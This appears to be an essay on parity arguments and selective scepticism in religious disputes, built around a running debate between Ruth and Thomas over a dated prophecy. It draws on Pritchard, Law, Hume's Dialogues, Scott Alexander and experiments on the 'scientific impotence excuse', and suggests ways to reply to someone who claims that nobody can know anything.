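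Pritchard's test is whether a commitment is impervious to sceptical arguments. This measures how a person holds a conviction, so it doesn't distinguish a Christian's conviction from an astrologer's. Crispin Wright's entitlement, described earlier, is narrower because it covers only what all inquiry needs. It would exclude astrology, but it would also exclude belief in God unless one of the arguments in the previous part shows that all reasoning depends on him.

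Pritchard can reply that he never meant to show that every hinge is equally good, or that any of them is true. He argued only that a lack of reasons at the deepest level isn't a special fault of religion. In later work he also denies that his view leads to relativism. He says that people who differ on some hinges still share many others and can reason from those, and that a person's hinges may gradually shift as her other beliefs change. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the Christian and the astrologer could never have a useful conversation. But to have one, they have to rely on evidence and arguments they both accept, and neither gains an advantage by calling a conviction a hinge.

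Critics of quasi-fideism include di Ceglie in 2017 and Bennett-Hunter, Gascoigne and de Ridder in 2019. De Ridder rejects it outright, arguing that its central claims are either implausible or have unattractive consequences. One such consequence seems to be that astrologers can use the same defence. Pritchard can accept that if he only wants to answer one objection to religion, but a believer who wants a reason to prefer her religion to astrology will need a further argument.

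### A rule for judging parity arguments

Someone who hears "you do the same" can ask three questions:

1. Which standard is the speaker asking us to apply?
2. Do the ordinary belief and the disputed belief both meet it?
3. Do rivals of the disputed belief meet it too?

If both beliefs meet the standard and the rivals don't, the argument succeeds, and the critic should either accept the disputed belief as reasonable or explain why the standard should be stricter. If the rival beliefs also meet the standard, the speaker has answered the charge that her belief is unusually flawed, but she has given no reason to prefer it to the rivals.

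Sometimes Ruth would win the argument. Suppose Thomas refuses to believe that the founder was born in a certain village, because the only evidence is a parish register and clerks make mistakes, yet he believes that the secretary was born there on the evidence of the same register. The standard is to accept an official record unless we have a particular reason to doubt it. Both entries meet that standard, and no other register names a different village. Thomas is applying a double standard, and he should accept both birthplaces or neither.

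Her remark about historians is less successful. If she means that we may trust a source until we have a particular reason not to, Thomas's historians meet this standard as far as anyone has shown. The founder met it too, until the letter described him composing the prophecy after the fighting was over. Changing the standard doesn't help her, just as it didn't under contextualism. If she relaxes it enough to readmit the founder, it also admits a rival prophet who called him a fraud. Tightening it enough to exclude Thomas's historians would exclude the founder too.

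## Checking for selective doubt and choosing a reply

Since Ruth's demand for equal standards doesn't save the creed, she has to fall back on her other remark, that nobody can really know anything. Thomas may wonder whether she believes it, because she didn't mention it when she explained the new place name, and she will probably check her train time before going home.

### Going nuclear

Law calls this retreat "going nuclear", because it destroys the case for every position, including the speaker's own. He imagines Mike, who is defending a New Age belief system. Mike uses reason as long as he isn't losing. When he runs out of answers, he says nobody can justify trusting reason, so every belief is a matter of faith. Once his opponent has left the room, he goes back to using reason to support his beliefs.

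The tactic works well in front of an audience. Mike can raise the problem in a few sentences, but his opponent has to solve a philosophical puzzle on the spot and grows visibly frustrated. Listeners may decide that Mike has won, although his argument undermines his own claims as much as his opponent's.

Law considers this dishonest because Mike doesn't really think that all beliefs are equally reasonable. He trusts his life to reason whenever he relies on his brakes, crosses a bridge or takes medicine.

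Some people cast doubt on truth instead of knowledge. Pontius Pilate asked "What is truth?" and left without waiting for an answer. Students who are losing an argument sometimes say that a claim "may be true for you, but it's not true for me". Law replies that a man who jumps off a tall building will fall, whatever he and his community believe about flying. He suspects that most people who talk this way also stop doing so when they are winning the argument.

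Heythrop College's *The Rationality of Religious And Other Belief Systems*, a summary of Law's research, lists appeals to scepticism alongside appeals to mystery and a strategy he calls "But it fits!", which roughly means reconciling each awkward fact with the belief. Ruth tried this strategy first, with her suggestion about the scribe, and turned to general doubt only when she couldn't make the letter fit.

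### Hume's door and window

Critics of religion can face the same charge. In David Hume's *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion* (1779), three friends discuss what reason can tell us about God. Demea, who is strictly orthodox, teaches his children how uncertain every science is so that they will accept the mysteries of religion. Philo, a sceptic, supports him by arguing that reason can't even explain what holds a stone together. Cleanthes, who thinks the order in nature is good evidence for God, answers that they will learn how sincere Philo is when the company breaks up and they see "whether you go out at the door or the window".

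Philo admits that he has to act and talk like everybody else, and says the only reason he needs is that he can't help it. Sextus had given a similar answer. If Philo is right, Ruth may check the time of her train and still be a sincere sceptic. The way she argues is better evidence of what she thinks. She can't help trusting her eyes on the stairs, but nothing forces her to argue next week that the founder's reputation for honesty supports the creed, so if she does, she is treating some evidence as good.

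Cleanthes's more serious complaint is that Philo accepts surprising results in science but saves his general doubt for theology. Cleanthes says it would be ridiculous to reject Newton's explanation of the rainbow because rays of light are too fine for people to understand. He argues that sceptics weigh the particular evidence on every other subject, and he takes their refusal to do so on religion as "a plain proof of prejudice and passion."

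Philo had already given a reason for the difference. In trade, morals and politics, we can keep checking our conclusions against experience, which outweighs the sceptic's subtle arguments. We have no such check when we speculate about the origin of the universe, so the sceptic's arguments weigh as much as the theologian's and we should suspend judgement. This is a much better reason than any Ruth has given. Ryan (2017), in *Academic Scepticism and Pyrrhonian Scepticism in Hume’s Dialogues*, nevertheless thinks that Cleanthes can answer Philo. Cleanthes sets out to argue for God using the same observations and methods as scientists. Philo therefore can't dismiss the argument without examining it, which he does in detail for much of the book.

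Ryan also points out that Philo doesn't press doubts about the external world, although Hume wrote elsewhere that such doubts would leave us unable to prove that God exists. According to Ryan, Philo doesn't press them because they would equally have undermined science and everyday beliefs. Philo could have ended the discussion in Ruth's way, but Hume has him argue about the evidence.

Philo accuses the clergy of selective doubt too. He says priests attacked human reason when people rarely questioned what they had learned as children, then defended it once people began to compare the religions of different nations. He calls them "sceptics in one age, dogmatists in another". Cleanthes replies that people naturally adopt the principles that best defend their doctrines, and that we have no stronger reason to think a principle true than finding that it supports true religion. By that rule, Ruth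 could adopt scepticism whenever it helped her church, so Cleanthes can hardly hold it and also treat Philo's uneven doubt as proof of prejudice.

In the last part of Hume's *Dialogues*, Philo seems to adopt Demea's view. He says that anyone who understands how imperfect reason is "will fly to revealed truth with the greatest avidity", and that philosophical scepticism is the first step towards being a sound Christian. It isn't clear that he means it. When Philo first offers to help Demea, early in the book, the narrator notices Cleanthes smiling as if he had caught Philo mocking them. *Irony and Argument in Dialogues, XII* (Davis, 2008) discusses the irony of the closing part. Even if Philo is sincere, he doesn't explain how to choose a revelation, and a Muslim could follow the same advice and turn to the Qur'an.

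In a note to that part, Hume suggests that sceptics and their opponents differ mainly in emphasis. Both admit that nobody can solve the difficulties about the senses and science, and that people have to go on believing and reasoning anyway. If so, Ruth and Thomas face the same difficulties and the same need to go on believing, which gives Ruth no advantage.

### Isolated demands for rigour

Scott Alexander describes a wider version of the fault in *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagines Heraclitus, the Greek philosopher who said that nobody steps into the same river twice, as a cattle thief in the Old West. When ranchers catch him, Heraclitus argues that nothing stays the same over time, so the cow is no longer the one they bought. But he expects his bank to recognise him when he withdraws his money.

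Alexander thinks Heraclitus could hold his theory honestly in two ways. He could live by it and give up property, like a holy madman. Or he could take part in ordinary life like a worldly scholar, respecting other people's cows while remembering that nothing lasts. Heraclitus goes wrong by applying the theory only to cows he wants.

People can doubt selectively without doubting everything. Alexander also imagines an official who judges research on the minimum wage. The official rejects one favourable study because its statistical threshold is too lax, and a stricter one because it shows only a correlation. He then rejects an enormous randomised trial because other researchers may have left their failures unpublished. Finally he accepts a weak, statistically insignificant result from six restaurants in Ohio because it counts against the minimum wage. Each of his objections is reasonable by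 itself, and his bias shows only when we compare the studies he rejects with the one he accepts.

Thomas therefore can't tell whether Ruth's doubt is selective just by listening to what she says about the letter. He needs to know how she treats evidence she likes. Suppose a historian found a diary whose author remembers reading the prophecy before the war. If Ruth would welcome the diary without asking whether anyone can know anything, she is demanding from the letter a certainty that she doesn't demand from the diary. (Alexander suggests a similar check for an argument in favour of the Gospels, which is to see whether it works equally well for Mormonism. This is a form of the substitution test.)

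### Whether the charge refutes the argument

A motorist who has never thought about speed cameras gets a fine and complains that the camera was badly calibrated. He could be right even if he says this only to avoid paying.

In the same way, Thomas can show that Ruth doesn't mean what she says without showing that anybody knows anything. Law leaves open whether Mike's argument is sound. He allows that trust in reason may ultimately be a dogma, but says this is beside the point. That is right if the question is whether Mike is honest, but not if it is whether his opponent's beliefs are justified. To answer that, the opponent needs one of the replies to scepticism described earlier. The opponent could also misuse the charge of dishonesty to avoid an argument he can't answer.

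Suspicious timing also doesn't prove that a speaker is insincere. People often examine an assumption only when it leads to a conclusion they dislike. A baker who has burned a cake may check the oven thermometer for the first time in years, which is sensible as long as he also accepts what the check shows about the cakes that turned out well. Similarly, Ruth may now sincerely doubt everything, even if she started doing so because she disliked the letter.

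### Experiments on unwelcome findings

Psychologists have studied a more limited defence, in which people decide that science can't settle a question. In *Falling on deaf ears*, Munro (2011) describes research he published the year before. Participants either believed or disbelieved the stereotype that links homosexuality to mental illness. They were college students, according to a press report reposted in the forum thread *about beliefs and scientific impotence*. Each read six short research summaries that either all supported the stereotype or all failed to support it. Munro left out the details of the methods so that participants couldn't find fault with them. Those who read findings against their own view agreed more strongly that science can't answer the question than those who read findings in favour of it or those in a control group. Munro calls this the "scientific impotence excuse".

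The people who had read unwelcome findings also became more doubtful about what science can tell us on other subjects, including spanking, herbal supplements, and astrology and personality. This complicates Law's account. Mike drops his doubt once he no longer needs it, but these participants extended theirs to questions nobody had challenged them on. They may have come to believe their own excuse, at least briefly. But the evidence is fairly weak. One reviewer calculated that the main tests had only about a 69% chance of detecting an effect of the size Munro found, whereas researchers usually aim for 80%.

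A larger study from 2021 supports the basic finding. Rosman, Kerwer and colleagues, in *Person- and Situation-Specific Factors in Discounting Science via Scientific Impotence Excuses*, registered their predictions in advance and analysed answers from 901 German adults. About half thought that acupuncture was better than massage for back pain, and the rest had no clear opinion. Everyone read eight invented studies comparing the treatments, along with four irrelevant ones. To reverse a result, the researchers simply swapped the words "acupuncture" and "massage". Participants then rated statements such as "this cannot be investigated by scientific methods" from 1 (do not agree at all) to 6 (fully agree). The average ratings were:

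| What the eight studies found | Believers in acupuncture | No clear opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Acupuncture works better | 2.68 | 2.95 |
| Massage works better | 3.08 | 2.90 |
| Four studies each way | 3.57 | 3.76 |

Believers doubted science 0.4 of a point more after unwelcome results than after welcome ones. They also doubted it less after welcome results than people who had no opinion did. This resembles Mike, who respects reason while it supports his beliefs. But the effect was modest. The middle of the scale is 3.5, and even believers who had read eight unwelcome studies leaned, on average, towards thinking that science could settle the matter.

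The conflicting studies produced the most doubt, even among people with no opinion to protect. That may be reasonable, since someone who has just read four studies on each side has some reason to think research isn't settling the question. So a person who says "science can't tell us" isn't always making an excuse.

Rosman and colleagues excluded people who preferred massage, so they tested the effect of unwelcome findings on only one side. They also relied on self-reports. They mention two earlier studies by Thomm and colleagues, about the effects of making pupils repeat a school year, which confirmed most of Munro's predictions.

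Friesen, Campbell and Kay (2015) studied a related defence, in which people fall back on claims that nobody can test. Ruth would be doing this if she said that the founder had foreseen the war "in spirit", no matter when he wrote the text. She would be changing the creed to avoid the evidence, whereas someone who appeals to general doubt keeps the creed and disputes the evidence.

None of these experiments tested global scepticism. Munro's participants and the German adults doubted whether science could answer certain questions, not whether anyone can know anything. The researchers also didn't follow the same person through winning an argument, losing it and starting again. Their results make Law's account of Mike more plausible, but we can't infer from them how many people who say "nobody knows anything" are like him.

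### Choosing a reply

Thomas can dispute one of the sceptical premises. This suits someone who has stated an argument and wants to know whether it is sound. Often the hidden premise is that knowledge requires certainty, which Thomas can reject in a sentence or two. The closure argument and the demon who tampers with our reasoning are much harder to answer, and philosophers who think those arguments fail disagree about why. Disputing premises also takes Thomas and Ruth away from discussing the letter, as a speaker like Mike wants. A reader who commented on Law's draft recommends Moore's argument as a short cut, because an honest sceptic does believe that he has seen hands. This may work against someone who is only pretending to doubt, but someone who really suspends judgement about his hands can dismiss it.

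Thomas can also grant the doubt and ask which belief is better supported by everyday standards. He might say that perhaps neither of them knows when the founder wrote, then ask what they would conclude about any other old text with the same evidence against it. This takes no philosophy and brings them back to the letter. But he should grant only that nobody *knows* anything. If he also grants that nobody has any reason to believe anything, he can no longer argue that one belief is better supported than the other.

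This reply fails with someone who denies that everyday standards have anything to do with truth. It is also less useful when people share no everyday standard. Most people agree roughly how to date a document, but Cleanthes and Philo disagreed about whether the methods used to explain rainbows also work for the origin of the universe.

Or Thomas can ask Ruth to apply her doubt to a belief she acts on. This is the quickest way to find out whether the doubt is selective, and it may surprise a sincere speaker who hasn't noticed how much else her argument applies to. The belief should resemble the disputed one as closely as possible. Cleanthes's window is a poor choice, because Ruth can say, as Philo did, that she can't help trusting her senses. A belief that rests on an old document would be better. Like the objection about proving too much, this reply fails against a consistent sceptic, who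 can doubt both beliefs.

It can also sound like an accusation of hypocrisy. Munro reports research in which people resisted unwelcome evidence less after someone had affirmed their values, and he suggests that a humble speaker may upset people less than a sarcastic one. Thomas will probably learn more if he asks the question out of curiosity.

It seems best for Thomas to start by comparing the evidence, because he can do that whether or not Ruth is sincere, and without first refuting scepticism. If she rejects everyday standards, he can ask about a belief of her own that depends on them. He needs to discuss the sceptical premises only if she cares about them.

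### One exchange, with the roles reversed

Thomas has shown Ruth the secretary's letter, and she has replied that nobody can really know anything. He agrees that he can't be certain and asks whether the letter makes the later date more likely. She answers that trusting old letters is simply his faith. He then asks how her church knows that it owns its hall, since the only proof is a deed in the same secretary's handwriting.

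Ruth might say that nobody knows who owns the hall either. That is consistent, but it gives her as much reason to suspend judgement about the creed as about the hall. She might say that she will keep using the hall and reciting the creed because she always has, which describes a habit without defending it. Or she might point out that a court has examined the deed but nobody has examined the letter. This is her best answer because it gives a relevant difference and replaces her doubt about everything with a doubt they can investigate, for instance by asking an expert to compare the handwriting. If the letter is genuine, Ruth should conclude that the founder probably wrote after the war. She needn't conclude that there is no God, because God could exist even if her church is wrong about its founder.

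Now suppose that Thomas is an atheist, and that there is no letter and no suspicious place name. A librarian finds the whole prophecy copied into an archive register, in an entry dated ninety years before the war. Thomas suggests that the clerk wrote the wrong year. Ruth then shows him a newspaper from the same decade that prints long passages of the text. Thomas has no answer, and says that nobody can really know anything. He argues that Ruth can't even prove that there was a past, so he will go on believing that the founder wrote after the war and that there is no God.

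Ruth can agree that neither of them is certain and ask which date the register and the newspaper support. Thomas may reply that clerks make mistakes far more often than people foresee wars, so he needs unusually good evidence. This doesn't require him to doubt everything, and it is a fair demand if he will say how much evidence would be enough. Suppose he starts with odds of 99 to 1 against the early date, and each document is a hundred times as likely to exist if that date is right as if it is wrong. The register brings the odds to about even. The newspaper, if it is independent of the register, brings them to about 100 to 1 in favour. If Thomas then asks for more, and would do so whatever Ruth found, he is behaving like the official who judged the minimum-wage studies.

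If he says instead that old registers prove nothing, Ruth can remind him that he recently used one to show that another church had misdated its scripture. He then has to withdraw that argument, explain why the other register was more reliable, or accept what this one shows.

If Thomas accepted the early date, he would have to explain how the founder could have written a detailed and accurate account of a war ninety years in advance. Such an account would be less surprising if someone who knew the future had inspired it. If he can't explain it another way, he should be somewhat less confident in his atheism, though he wouldn't have to believe in God.

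General doubt may still require Thomas to give up less than Ruth does. Some people call themselves atheists because they don't believe in God, without claiming that there is no God. If Thomas were an atheist of this kind, he could suspend judgement about God and remain one, while Ruth would have to give up a belief. But he would still have to stop saying that the founder wrote after the war.
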